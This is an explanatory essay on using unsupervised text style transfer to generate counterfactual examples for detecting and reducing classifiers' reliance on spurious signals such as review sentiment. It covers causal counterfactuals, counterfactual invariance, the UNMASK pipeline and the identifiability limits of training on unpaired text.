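# Using unsupervised text style transfer to build counterfactual examples

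## Counterfactual examples and style transfer without pairs

Text style transfer rewrites a text to change one attribute, such as its formality or sentiment, while keeping the rest of its content the same. A counterfactual example is a version of a text that differs from the original in one chosen feature and in whatever must change along with it. Researchers use such examples to test whether a machine-learning model depends on that feature, and to train it not to. Style transfer comes from language generation and counterfactuals come from the theory of causation, but both result in a version of a text with one thing changed. Style transfer is therefore an obvious candidate for producing counterfactual examples in bulk, especially with "unsupervised" methods, which learn from ordinary collections of text rather than from sentences paired with their rewrites.

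### Two versions of one review

An online shop that wants to display its most useful product reviews first might train a classifier on old reviews, using readers' "helpful" votes as the label. The classifier might then score positive reviews higher than negative ones, largely regardless of what else they say. A shopper looking for boots would see praise at the top of the page and a careful complaint about the heel much further down.

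The example is adapted from *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* by Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), which also explains how such a fault could arise even if no one believes that praise is useful. People who review books may be more positive than people who review clothes, and book buyers may also be more likely to click "helpful". Product category would then affect both sentiment and votes, so sentiment would predict the votes without influencing them. This would make sentiment a spurious signal, one that predicts the label in the training data but should not affect the answer.

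Classifiers pick up signals of this kind. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to predict whether Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery were helpful. They used star ratings as a proxy for sentiment and set the threshold for "helpful" so that 30% of positive reviews and 70% of negative ones passed. (The tilt towards praise in the shop example is the reverse of this, and is an assumption.) On test reviews where the association was reversed, with 80% of positive reviews counting as helpful, the classifier trained in the ordinary way did worse than chance.

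Now put two versions of one review through the shop's classifier:

- "Terrible boots. Wore them for two weeks, mostly in the rain, in my usual size 9."
- "Wonderful boots. Wore them for two weeks, mostly in the rain, in my usual size 9."

If the classifier scores the negative version 0.45 and the positive version 0.80, the 0.35 gap is due to sentiment, because nothing else differs. Comparing the average scores of all positive and all negative reviews could not establish this, because the positive reviews may also be longer or more often about books.

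The same pair can help fix the classifier. The shop can give both versions the same label and add the new one to the training data. If it does this for every review, sentiment no longer predicts the label. Or it can penalise the classifier during training for scoring the two versions differently, by adding a term like |f(x) − f(x′)|, where f is the classifier's score and x and x′ are the two versions. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) describes both methods.

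The reviewer wrote only one review of the boots, so the review that the same person would have written after liking them does not exist. Feder and colleagues treat this as a case of the fundamental problem of causal inference, which is that nobody ever observes both outcomes for one unit. People can write the missing text by hand, usually well but at some expense. Word lists are cheaper. Veitch and colleagues replaced each adjective on a positive list with a random adjective from a negative list, and vice versa. But a sentence like "I would buy these again" contains no such adjective, so its sentiment would not change. Researchers are therefore interested in systems that can rewrite the whole review.

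### What the field counts as style

*Deep Learning for Text Style Transfer* (Jin, Jin et al., 2020), a survey of more than 100 articles, defines text style transfer as controlling the style attributes of a text while preserving its content. A rewriter takes a text x, which has attribute value a, and a requested value a′, and returns a new text x′. In the survey's example, x is "Come and sit!", a′ is "formal", and x′ is "Please consider taking a seat." The input text distinguishes this task from generating formal sentences, which could be about anything.

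Linguists roughly define style as the manner of expression rather than the meaning. Formality fits that definition, but sentiment doesn't, because changing "the boots are terrible" to "the boots are wonderful" changes what the review claims about the boots. Sentiment has still been one of the field's standard tasks for years, and *Review of Text Style Transfer Based on Deep Learning* by Li, Pu and colleagues (2020) also lists emotion and tense among the aspects of style.

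Because neural rewriters learn a style from large collections of text that exhibit it, the field came to define style by those collections. Jin and colleagues explain that, given two collections, whatever stays constant between them is content and whatever varies is style. A training procedure that can turn informal sentences into formal ones will therefore run just as well on negative and positive reviews, or on past and present tense. Sentiment labels are also very easy to get. The widely used Yelp dataset puts low-rated reviews in one collection and high-rated reviews in the other.

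Hu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Text Style Transfer*, concede that changing a text's sentiment arguably changes its meaning, but they include sentiment anyway because the methods work on any labelled attribute. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, still use the data-driven definition and write "style and attribute transfer" to cover both kinds of change.

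This broad definition of style is mostly useful for building counterfactual examples, since any attribute can be a spurious signal. But it also leaves "content" without a fixed meaning. *Multiple-Attribute Text Style Transfer* (2018) treats the category of the reviewed product as an attribute to control, alongside sentiment and the reviewer's gender, while the shop needs the category to stay unchanged.

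### Paired, unpaired and unlabelled text

Some rewriters learn much as translation systems do, from paired (or "parallel") text in which each sentence comes with its rewritten version. Such data is scarce because people usually have to write it. Jin and colleagues describe a formality dataset of about 50,000 pairs, for which crowdworkers wrote formal versions of informal sentences from Yahoo Answers.

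Unpaired text with attribute labels is much easier to find. For example, a dataset might contain negative reviews and positive reviews, with none in one group matched to a review in the other. The Yelp data has at least 250,000 sentences in each group. Most research on style transfer has used this setting, but the terminology is confusing. Many paper titles use "unsupervised" because the rewriter is trained without correct outputs. Hu and colleagues use "non-parallel supervised" because someone supplied the labels, and they reserve "purely unsupervised" for text with no labels.

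That unlabelled setting is rarer. *TextSETTR* (2020) drew its training text from a set of 233.1 million Amazon reviews without sentiment labels. It used a few examples to indicate the wanted change and swapped the sentiment in 73.7% of cases, as judged by a separate classifier. *A Survey of Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee, Lango and colleagues, 2024) describes another approach, which first trains a network to turn sentences into numerical codes and back. The difference between the average code of 100 positive sentences and that of 100 negative ones then gives a "sentiment vector", which can be added to or subtracted from the code of a new sentence to change its sentiment. Both approaches still need a few labels at the end, because someone has to indicate which of the many differences between texts is the wanted one. Mukherjee and colleagues also caution that unlabelled methods have mostly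 been tested on sentiment.

Another option now is to ask a large language model to rewrite the text. Pauli and colleagues observe that these models can rewrite text in a variety of styles with no training data for the task. Work on unpaired collections has still continued, and *RT-SFT* (2026) uses roundtrip translation to build a rewriter from them.

### One edit, two kinds of label

However a rewriter is trained, its output needs a label before we can use it to test or train a classifier. That label depends on both the text and the task.

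Suppose a rewriter turns "Bad shoes!" into "Great shoes!". For a sentiment classifier, this edit is label-flipping because it changes a feature the task depends on, so the correct answer goes from negative to positive. For the helpfulness classifier, the same edit is label-preserving because both reviews are about equally unhelpful to a shopper. Feder and colleagues describe a test for each kind of edit. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that should flip the true label and checks whether the prediction flips too. An invariance test changes something that has no causal effect on the label and checks whether the prediction stays the same.

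Confusing the two harms the classifier. Training a sentiment classifier on the shoe pair with the same label for both versions teaches it to ignore sentiment, which is what it is supposed to detect. Training the helpfulness classifier with opposite labels makes the original fault worse.

Sloppy rewriting also seems more likely to produce wrong labels in the label-preserving case. If a rewriter changes "Bad shoes!" into "Great phone!", the label "positive" is still right. But if it makes a long boot review positive and drops the sizing advice, the new review may be less helpful, which would make the copied helpfulness label wrong.

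Sentiment might, however, have some legitimate influence on helpfulness. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a very enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer and more detailed review, which helps readers more. They leave it to the analyst to decide which dependencies count as spurious. For the shop, it is probably sensible to treat detail as relevant to helpfulness, and sentiment as relevant only through its effect on detail.

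### A counterfactual in three steps

In the theory of causation, a "counterfactual" is what would have happened in a particular case had one thing been different, a stricter sense than "a text with one thing changed". *Structural counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2013) briefly sets out the computer scientist Judea Pearl's procedure for working this out. It requires a causal model, meaning a set of variables, a function that fixes each variable's value from the others, and some background conditions that the model leaves unexplained. The procedure's three steps are called abduction, action and prediction.

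A review might read, "Bad boots. Two weeks of rain and my feet were soaked. Order a size up." In a simple model of how it was written, the background includes the product and the reviewer's circumstances and writing habits. The product affects the sentiment, and the sentiment and background together produce the text.

1. Abduction infers the background from the text in hand. The product is a pair of boots, the reviewer wore them for two wet weeks and found them small, and this is someone who writes short sentences and gives advice. Much remains uncertain, so strictly the step yields probabilities.
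2. Action sets the sentiment to positive and disconnects it from whatever normally determines it. Everything inferred in the abduction step stands.
3. Prediction runs the model forward again: "Great boots. Two weeks of rain and my feet stayed dry. Order a size up."

Whether the positive version of the review should say the feet stayed dry is debatable. If the leak is part of the background, it has to stay in the review, and the reviewer must like the boots anyway. Whether the leak is kept depends on the model, which someone has to choose.

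The action step is easy to confuse with conditioning on positive sentiment, which is weaker. Suppose half of all reviews are about books, but 90% of positive reviews are. A typical positive review will then be about a book nine times out of ten, because positive sentiment is evidence of a book. If we instead make a randomly chosen reviewer positive, whatever the product, the review will be about a book half the time. If we ask what the boot buyer would have written had they been positive, the review will be about boots. Pearl calls these three levels association, intervention and counterfactual.

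Hu and Li (2022), in *A Causal Lens for Controllable Text Generation*, place style transfer at the counterfactual level and map it onto the three steps. An encoder network compresses the original text into a list of numbers z, which stands for the background. The requested attribute a′ replaces the old one. A decoder network then writes a new text from z and a′. Hu and Li acknowledge that older rewriters of the same general design follow nearly the same procedure. But those rewriters don't represent what ties sentiment to category, so in causal terms they remain at the level of association. Feder and colleagues make a more general criticism that automated rewriting mostly lacks a formal account of how the text came about, and can therefore miss spurious correlations or introduce new ones.

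The chance element in the individual case is also missing. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) illustrates this with a game of guessing a fair coin. Guessing heads and guessing tails each win half the time, so no experiment on the two guesses will show a difference. Yet a player who has just won knows that the other guess would have lost. Knowing this requires knowing the mechanism and how the coin landed this time, because averages are not enough.

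We can approximate a true counterfactual for text that a language model wrote. Such a model can pick each word by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, infer noise values that are consistent with an observed sentence, alter the model, and generate again with the same noise. The result still depends on the assumed mechanism, because two mechanisms can produce the same results under every intervention and still imply different counterfactuals. We can't do the same for a review written by a person, because we know of no mechanism to rerun.

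How much this matters depends on the use. To test the helpfulness classifier, the shop needs a fluent review that differs from the original in sentiment and in what follows from sentiment, not the exact sentence the boot buyer would have written. Such a review is easier to produce, but a rewriter trained on unpaired text can still fail to produce one.

### The difference between two collections

A rewriter that learns from two collections of text learns to turn members of one into plausible members of the other. This changes sentiment alone only if the collections differ in nothing else. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer using Language Models as Discriminators* (2018) states that the content extracted from the two collections must follow the same distribution. Found text often violates this condition. Hu and colleagues point out that most people love pizza, so a review that mentions pizza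 is likely to be positive, however carefully restaurant reviews are sampled.

In *Text Style Transfer with Confounders*, Shen, Barzilay and Jaakkola deliberately made the violation severe. They used negative Amazon reviews of clothing and of home and kitchen goods, and positive reviews of electronics and phone accessories. An existing method trained on these collections turned a complaint that a shirt was too tight and the sizing off into "this case was great . the protection seems great ." The output has the right sentiment but describes a phone case instead of a shirt. Under the data-driven definition of style, this is not an error, because product category varied between the collections along with sentiment. It is an error only relative to the choice to change sentiment and nothing else, and the collections contain no record of that choice.

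The shop has the same problem if its positive reviews are mostly about books and its negative ones mostly about shoes. Its rewriter may turn "Bad shoes!" into "Great read!". The helpfulness score then goes up, and nobody can tell how much of the rise comes from the praise and how much from the change from shoes to books.

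## Choosing the signal and stating what must stay fixed

Someone has to write down which difference between the collections is the wanted one. "The classifier overrates praise" is a reasonable suspicion but too vague to edit by. The shop could turn it into a specification with four parts:

- **Signal:** the reviewer's overall sentiment towards the product.
- **Values:** negative and positive.
- **Fixed:** the product, how long and in what conditions the reviewer used it, the sizing advice, the amount of detail and the writing style.
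- **Free to change:** whatever the new sentiment entails, such as "terrible" becoming "wonderful".

The last part causes most of the trouble, although grammar is the easy case. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed rules to swap the gender or race mentioned in a text. When the rules change "the female patient" to "the male patient", they also change "she" to "he" in the next sentence and leave all other text unchanged.

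The leaking boots example is harder, because the positive version could keep the soaked feet or make them dry. The sentence is useful to a shopper because it reports on waterproofing, whatever the result, so the shop could keep the topic fixed and let the finding change. Doing so would be a poor choice for a classifier that detects product defects.

Two people can also agree on a signal but edit it differently. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models favour certain applicants in hiring, and changed gender through pronouns, first names or explicit markers such as "male Director". For Claude Sonnet 4, female candidates had an advantage of 2.8 to 5.1 percentage points across four versions of the gender edit. Some of that spread may be chance, but it is a good reason to record the edit as well as the signal.

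The specification also has to cover how the edit affects the correct answer. Demir and colleagues sort about 2,500 pairs of prompts into three groups: "invariant" if both versions should get the same response, "dependent" if the response requires the demographic information, and "agnostic" if either is acceptable. Anyone who labels a pair "dependent" must cite the content that should differ. The shop could adopt this rule and require a colleague who thinks sentiment matters to helpfulness to name what a shopper would learn from it.

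### Length and negation

Reward models, which score a language model's responses and stand in for human preferences in training, often score longer responses higher, so length itself is often suspected of affecting the score. But lengthening a text always adds something, even if it is only padding, so no edit can change length alone.

A specification should state the signal to be added and the properties that must stay fixed. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses maths questions, each with a concise correct answer, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect answer. Correctness is fixed, and the test is whether wordiness alone leads a reward model to prefer an incorrect answer. This is a narrower requirement than ignoring length altogether, which can do harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites results in which two methods of suppressing length lowered overall accuracy at predicting human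 preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people favoured the longer response.

Negation raises a different problem. MNLI is a dataset for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Annotators who had to write a contradiction often just negated the premise, so words like "not" predict the label "contradiction". This correlation looks spurious, but deleting "not" from a sentence usually changes its meaning.

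Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate such cases with two probabilities from the theory of causation. Take an example with label y that contains some feature. The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different:

PN = P(Y(feature changed) ≠ y | feature present, Y = y)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) starts from an example that lacks the feature and has another label. It is the chance that adding the feature would produce y:

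PS = P(Y(feature added) = y | feature absent, Y ≠ y)

Y(…) is the correct label after the edit, and PN and PS both average over the rest of the text. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious to the extent that its PS falls short of 1. A director's name in a film review has low PN and low PS, so it is irrelevant. Negation has high PN but low PS, so it is necessary but not sufficient. They estimated PN by having a language model replace the feature and then relabelling the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. The sample was only 20 examples, but the gap between punctuation and the other two features is large.

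A classifier should ignore irrelevant features, but Joshi and colleagues argue that it should not ignore necessary ones. When they erased word overlap from a classifier's internal representation, its accuracy on the task fell sharply, while erasing punctuation made little difference.

Testing for over-reliance is also harder with a necessary feature, because the test has to hold the feature fixed and change the context, which introduces other difficulties. On pairs with high word overlap but no entailment, the classifier RoBERTa-large scored 93.6% when the pairs came from MNLI and 56.2% when they came from HANS, a test set built to detect reliance on overlap. The HANS pairs also require understanding constructions that are rare in MNLI, so we can't attribute the whole drop to reliance on overlap.

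*Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) distinguishes two meanings of "spurious." On the first view, every simple correlation between a single input feature and a label is spurious, because no word should determine the label on its own. On the second, causal view, a correlation is spurious if no direct causal link explains it. For example, the correlation between the word "not" and a label is spurious on the first view, but often isn't on the second.

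Choosing a narrower signal can sometimes avoid the problem. Suppose the premise says that a sum grows over time and the hypothesis is "The sum will not grow." Changing the hypothesis to "The sum will grow" removes the negation and flips the label, whereas changing it to "The sum will stay flat" removes the word "not" but keeps the contradiction. A classifier needs the *meaning* of negation to do the task, but a good one could ignore the *presence of particular negation words*. Both are called "negation", but only the second gives a label-preserving edit.

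### Counterfactual invariance

Once the signal is settled, we can say exactly what ignoring it would mean. Write Z for the signal and X(z) for the text as it would have been had the signal taken the value z, with all else left alone. Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f *counterfactually invariant* to Z if

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for all values z and z′, apart from cases of probability zero. The helpfulness classifier would have to give the boot review the same score in its negative and positive versions, and do so for every other review too.

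Nobody observes both versions of a text, so Veitch and colleagues looked for a consequence of invariance that can be observed in ordinary data. An invariant predictor can use only the part of the text that the signal does not influence. How that part relates to the signal depends on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

When the label is a helpfulness vote, the text causes it, because readers vote on what they have read. Suppose that detail makes reviews helpful, that positive and negative reviews are equally detailed, and that book buyers both praise more and vote more generously. An invariant classifier that scores reviews by their detail then gives positive and negative reviews the same distribution of scores. This is written f(X) ⊥ Z, where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of".

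Among reviews that readers voted helpful, though, positive and negative reviews should get different scores. A positive review may have received its votes from generous book buyers, whereas a negative one more likely earned them through detail. The negative reviews in this group will therefore be more detailed on average, and forcing equal scores within the group would penalize the classifier for correct scores.

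Now suppose the task is to predict a film's star rating from a review, with genre as the signal. The reviewer has a rating in mind and writes the text to explain it, so the label causes the text. If 80% of comedies and 40% of horror films get good ratings, an accurate classifier will predict good ratings more often for comedies, even if it ignores genre completely. Its predictions should match across genres only among films with the same rating, which is the condition f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. (This condition also applies to helpfulness votes if sentiment and votes are associated only because of how someone selected the data, and the association is purely spurious.)

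The wrong choice can make a classifier less stable. Veitch and colleagues trained classifiers with a penalty for violating one condition or the other, then tested them on reviews with swapped adjectives. The matching penalty made predictions more stable. When the task was to predict whether a product was tagged "Clothing", a label that caused the text, the mismatched penalty made the classifier more sensitive to the swaps.

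Both conditions assume that the part of the text unaffected by the signal is also statistically independent of it. For f(X) ⊥ Z | Y, this independence only has to hold within each label. The shop's data breaks the assumption because praise is correlated with a review being about a book, even though it doesn't cause the review to be about one. A penalty based on f(X) ⊥ Z would therefore also push the classifier to discard information about the product. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method is too conservative in such cases.

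Satisfying the right condition also doesn't guarantee invariance. Suppose a classifier marks positive boot reviews and negative book reviews as helpful and rejects the rest. With equal numbers of each kind, it accepts half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, as a classifier that ignored sentiment might. Yet changing the sentiment of any review would flip its answer. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of such independence conditions bounds how often a yes-or-no prediction would stay the same if the signal changed. This is a strong argument for building actual pairs, which let the shop compare the two scores review by review.

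Fawkes and Evans also show that in almost all causal models with discrete variables, an invariant predictor can use only variables that the signal does not influence. If sentiment influenced everything in a review, the only invariant classifier would give every review the same score. The "fixed" part of the specification therefore also lists what the classifier may still use.

### UNMASK: from a proposed pattern to a verified edit

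*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for spurious signals that a line of code can detect. On MNLI, its pipeline works as follows.

1. **Propose patterns.** The language model GPT-4o reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. Each comes with a Python expression that is true or false for any sentence pair, such as whether the hypothesis contains one of 21 negation words. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description, and GPT-4o repairs faulty code. Removing bad and duplicate patterns cuts 625 proposals to 172.
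2. **Test them statistically.** The pipeline runs every expression on 5,000 examples and looks for associations with a label, correcting for the number of tests. An association must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and appear again in a held-out 30% of the data. The ten best-scoring patterns go forward.
3. **Screen the classifier.** This step uses examples that contain the pattern but whose correct label is *not* the one the pattern predicts. If the classifier still predicts that label more often than it does when the pattern is absent, it may be relying on the pattern. All ten passed.
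4. **Edit and verify.** GPT-4o makes a small edit to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the edited pair without seeing the original label. If either check fails, GPT-4o tries again with feedback and a history of its attempts.
5. **Measure the effect.** A pattern counts as confirmed if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, and the drop is statistically significant.

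*UNMASK* reports an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction in MNLI. Its introduction gives this figure for the word "never", but the detailed results give it for a list of 21 words that includes "never". The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contains a listed word as when it doesn't. This ratio describes the dataset, and a classifier trained on the data might not use the pattern. BERT does appear to use it, since removing the listed words lowered the classifier's probability of "contradiction" by 7.9 points on average.

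The pipeline confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Word overlap had the largest effect on BERT, at 15 points. The pattern that failed for both classifiers, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, had the highest odds ratio, 10.01. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee that a model uses it. That is surely true in general, but this pattern is weak evidence for it. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by 7.4 points, about as much as removing the negation words did. The drop was not statistically significant, but the test had only 27 pairs, so BERT may well use the pattern.

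An accepted edit can remove the listed words and leave the sentence as negative as before. One original hypothesis says that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form, because "no one knows" the construction style. The edited version says that they "cannot" use the form because the style "is unknown". The instructions to GPT-4o forbid swapping in unlisted synonyms, but the edit passed because "cannot" is not among the 21 words. The 7.9 points therefore measure BERT's dependence on a list of words, and perhaps on other wording that changed along with them. A human reviewer audited 100 accepted edits from MNLI and a second dataset, and found that 98 had removed the pattern and 94 had kept the correct label.

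On two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, the pipeline found sentiment patterns such as "contains *superb*, *excellent* or *wonderful*", with average odds ratios of about 5. Thirteen of these patterns had enough examples to test on BERT, and the pipeline confirmed none of them. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because sentiment words are part of what the task measures. But the edits had to preserve the label, so a review that lost "superb" still expressed a positive opinion using different words. The result suggests that BERT does not need those particular words when the sentiment stays the same. It does not show that sentiment words have no effect on a sentiment classifier.

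#### Removing several patterns at once

When a text contains several patterns, GPT-4o by default tries to remove them all at once. The Nepal edit removed four patterns. Each pattern that the code confirms is gone then gets credit for the shift in probability, even if another pattern caused the shift. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat the measured effect as an upper bound on each pattern's contribution.

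They also ran a stricter variant that removes one pattern and preserves the others, but only on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. Joint removal had confirmed all ten patterns there, but the stricter variant did not confirm interjections for BERT, although removing them jointly with other patterns had lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 24 points. The MNLI counts of nine and six come only from joint removal. Several of those patterns overlap heavily (three are versions of word overlap), so the number that matter individually could be lower. A specification that lists the other patterns as fixed requires the stricter edit, even though it is harder to make.

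The expressions can also sort training data into groups, such as contradictions with and without a negation word, which a debiasing method can then balance. The best method on MNLI raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%, and RoBERTa's by about four points from a higher start. On CivilComments, retraining only BERT's last layer raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% in earlier work that used hand-labelled groups. Automatic patterns can evidently replace hand labels in this case. The value of the causal check is less clear. Dropping the one unconfirmed pattern improved BERT's result by 1.2 points, which is less than the variation between training runs, and gave RoBERTa no consistent benefit.

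### When code is enough

Code works well for anything one can count or look up. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold markers and the share of a response's words that also appear in the query. These tests take little compute and give the same answer every time. Language models are less dependable even on simple patterns. When Ravuru and Srivastava asked Qwen3-32B whether patterns were present, its answers matched the code's 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% when a pattern combined several conditions.

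Topic, style and tone can't be captured by a code expression, so a search limited to code will miss them. In one part of a benchmark for reward models, Ravuru and Srivastava tested 95 candidate patterns and found no significant association. They could not tell whether the data was free of spurious signals or contained some that their expressions couldn't capture.

These signals have to be specified in words, and a model has to apply the specification. Arcuschin and colleagues specify each signal, such as writing formality or English proficiency, with one instruction for adding it and another for removing it. One language model makes the edits, and another discards signals whose edits introduce other differences. To compare tone, Demir and colleagues have three language models judge whether warmth, formality, directness and hedging are consistent between responses, and take the median score.

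The shop will need a mixture of signals. Code can check that "size 9" and "two weeks" survive the rewrite, and the catalogue lists each product's category. Sentiment needs an attribute classifier or a judge, because word lists miss too much of it. The working definition of sentiment then becomes whatever that classifier responds to. If it was trained on star ratings in which books score well, it may treat the mention of a novel as praise.

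## What unpaired text can and cannot determine

Training on unpaired text typically pushes a rewriter's outputs, taken together, to resemble the target collection. Many different rewriters can do this equally well, even with unlimited reviews and collections that differ only in sentiment.

### Four topics and 24 mappings

Suppose the negative and positive reviews each cover boots, books, headphones and saucepans in equal shares. One rewriter makes each negative review positive and keeps its topic. Another also makes each review positive but changes its topic, turning boots into books, books into headphones, headphones into saucepans and saucepans into boots. Both produce a collection with a quarter of its reviews on each topic, just like the real positive reviews.

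There are 4! = 24 one-to-one mappings between the topics. If the reviews within each topic also come out in the right proportions, all 24 mappings reproduce the positive collection exactly, but only one keeps every topic, and nine keep none. Comparing the output with real positive reviews cannot distinguish the mappings, because they all produce the same collection. In statistical terms, the right rewriter is not *identifiable*, meaning that even unlimited data would be compatible with more than one answer.

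Unequal topic shares rule out some wrong rewrites. If the shares were 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% in both collections, only the correct one-to-one mapping of topics would preserve them. But a rewriter could still turn some boot reviews into book reviews and an equal number of book reviews into boot reviews. It could also keep the topic but change the details. If "runs small" and "runs large" are equally common among boot reviews in both collections, swapping them doesn't change how often each appears, and the shop would get fluent, positive boot reviews with the wrong sizing advice.

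*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form of the problem. Let g* be the rewriter we want, and let m be a continuous one-to-one map that shuffles the source texts among themselves without changing their overall distribution. Then g*(m(x)), which shuffles before rewriting, matches the target collection as well as g*(x) does. For a normal distribution with mean μ, the reflection m(x) = 2μ − x is such a map. Earlier work found that such maps exist for all continuous distributions under mild conditions.

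The effect is easy to see in images. In one experiment, six methods based on matching distributions had to rotate upright handwritten digits by 90 degrees. Their average errors were between 0.60 and 0.81, and they often produced a rotated version of a different digit.

In practice, a rewriter's architecture and the other terms in its training objective favour some mappings over others, and copying most of the input is often the easiest to learn. A rewriter can therefore keep the topic even when the data would also allow it to change the topic. The mapping then comes from the rewriter's design rather than the data, so the shop has to check whether it is the right one.

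### What imbalance costs

When the collections differ in category as well as sentiment, exact matching requires errors rather than merely permitting them. Suppose 80% of negative reviews are about clothing and 20% are about electronics, while the positive reviews have the reverse proportions. If 100 negative reviews are rewritten to match the positive collection exactly, the number about clothing must fall from 80 to 20, so at least 60 reviews must change category.

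The same argument works for any number of categories. Let p(k) be the share of category k among the negative reviews and q(k) its share among the positive ones. The reviews that start and end in category k can't make up more than the smaller of the two shares, so

P(category changes) ≥ 1 − Σ min(p(k), q(k)) = ½ Σ |p(k) − q(k)|.

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two sets of shares, here ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. This is only a minimum, because a rewriter that turned all the clothing reviews into electronics reviews, and vice versa, would change every review's category and still reproduce the positive collection.

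If the match only has to be approximate, the rewriter can change fewer categories. When the output's category shares are within total variation distance δ of the positive collection's, the rewriter must still change the category of at least a fraction 0.6 − δ of the texts, so a closer match raises this minimum. The shop wants a rewriter that keeps every category, and such a rewriter would miss the positive collection's shares by the full 0.6.

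When the collections share no categories, the bound is 100%. The review collections that Shen, Barzilay and Jaakkola used had no categories in common, so matching required changes such as turning a complaint about a shirt into praise for a phone case.

*Controlling Neural Language Generation* (Shen, 2022) reports a cleaner test with punctuation. All negative sentences ended in a full stop, and 90% of positive sentences ended in an exclamation mark. A rewriter that exactly matches the target collection must therefore change the punctuation in at least 90% of sentences. A rewriter trained directly to convert between the two collections kept the punctuation in only 4.5% of test sentences. A separate classifier judged that 65.1% of its outputs had the requested sentiment, though rewrites by people scored only 76.8%. The rewriter seems to have learned the punctuation at least as well as the sentiment.

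### Which content can be recovered

Matching can work if the content is irregular enough and the styles are simple enough. Shen, Lei and colleagues (2017), in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment*, made this argument for text. In their model, each sentence x comes from a style y and a content z, and both collections draw z from the same distribution p(z). The aim is to recover how sentences in one style pair up with sentences in the other:

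p(x₁, x₂ | y₁, y₂) = ∫ p(z) p(x₁ | y₁, z) p(x₂ | y₂, z) dz

Unpaired text gives only the separate distributions of x₁ and x₂. Their joint distribution can be recovered only if any two different styles produce different distributions of text.

A simple example violates it. Let z be a vector of independent standard normal variables, and let a style be an affine transformation, x = Az + b plus noise. The distribution of z is the same in every direction around zero, so rotating z changes nothing observable. If the first coordinate measured how much a review praises the fit and the second how much it praises the durability, a quarter turn would exchange remarks about fit for remarks about durability, and the two collections would look the same as before.

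Shen and colleagues then argue that a mixture of several normal distributions removes the ambiguity. In their lemma, they claim that if at least two components have different covariance matrices, every invertible affine style gives a different distribution. This condition is too weak. In a mixture of two normal distributions centred on zero, with covariances I and 2I, the covariances differ, but a rotation still leaves the mixture unchanged. Shen's later thesis repeats the lemma in the same form. Recovery requires that no affine transformation except the identity leaves p(z) unchanged. A mixture whose components are positioned asymmetrically will usually satisfy this, so irregular content can reveal the correspondence that symmetrical content, such as the four equal topics, hides.

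A second example uses the fact that language is very irregular. Suppose style replaces every word with a code word, and content is a table M of how often each word follows every other word. Breaking the code means finding a reordering P of the vocabulary such that PᵀM₁P ≈ M₂, where M₁ and M₂ are the tables for the two styles. This is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same shape (the graph isomorphism problem), but it becomes much easier if each word has a distinctive pattern of neighbours.

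Shen and colleagues tested this on 200,000 ordinary review sentences and a different 200,000 in code. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures overlap in wording with a correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Their cross-alignment method, which trains a model so that its rewritten sentences match real ones as a group, scored 57.4 when every word was in code. Matching words by frequency scored 1.2. Unpaired text evidently determined much of the code, though a translation system trained on paired sentences scored 97.2.

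However, the cipher experiment was set up favourably. Both collections were sampled from the same reviews, so their content matched, and the "style" was a fixed one-to-one substitution. On sentiment, where neither condition is guaranteed, human judges found that the method changed the sentiment and kept the meaning for 41.5% of sentences. In one case it changed "i love the ladies here !" to "i hate the doctor here !", swapping the topic as well as the sentiment.

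The lemma also covers only affine styles. A neural network can represent far more complicated maps. If those are allowed, the shuffling maps that Shrestha and colleagues describe are possible again, however lopsided the content is, so some other constraint has to narrow the choice of map.

Matching smaller groups separately, such as negative boot reviews with positive boot reviews, rules out 23 of the 24 topic mappings. *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability* (2025) cites an earlier result that as few as two such groups can be enough, but the groups have to differ in the right ways. Matching by product does not stop a rewriter from swapping "runs small" with "runs large".

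Another option is to supply a few pairs. Shrestha and colleagues prove that a single correct pair can identify the whole map if the map is also sparse, in the sense that for every input coordinate, some set of output coordinates has that input as its only common influence. Sparsity leaves only reorderings and separate rescalings of the coordinates. Distribution matching reduces these to a finite number, and a randomly chosen pair rules out all but the right one with probability one. For the digits, one pair was enough and brought the error down to 0.20. Turning outlines into rotated photographs of shoes required ten pairs.

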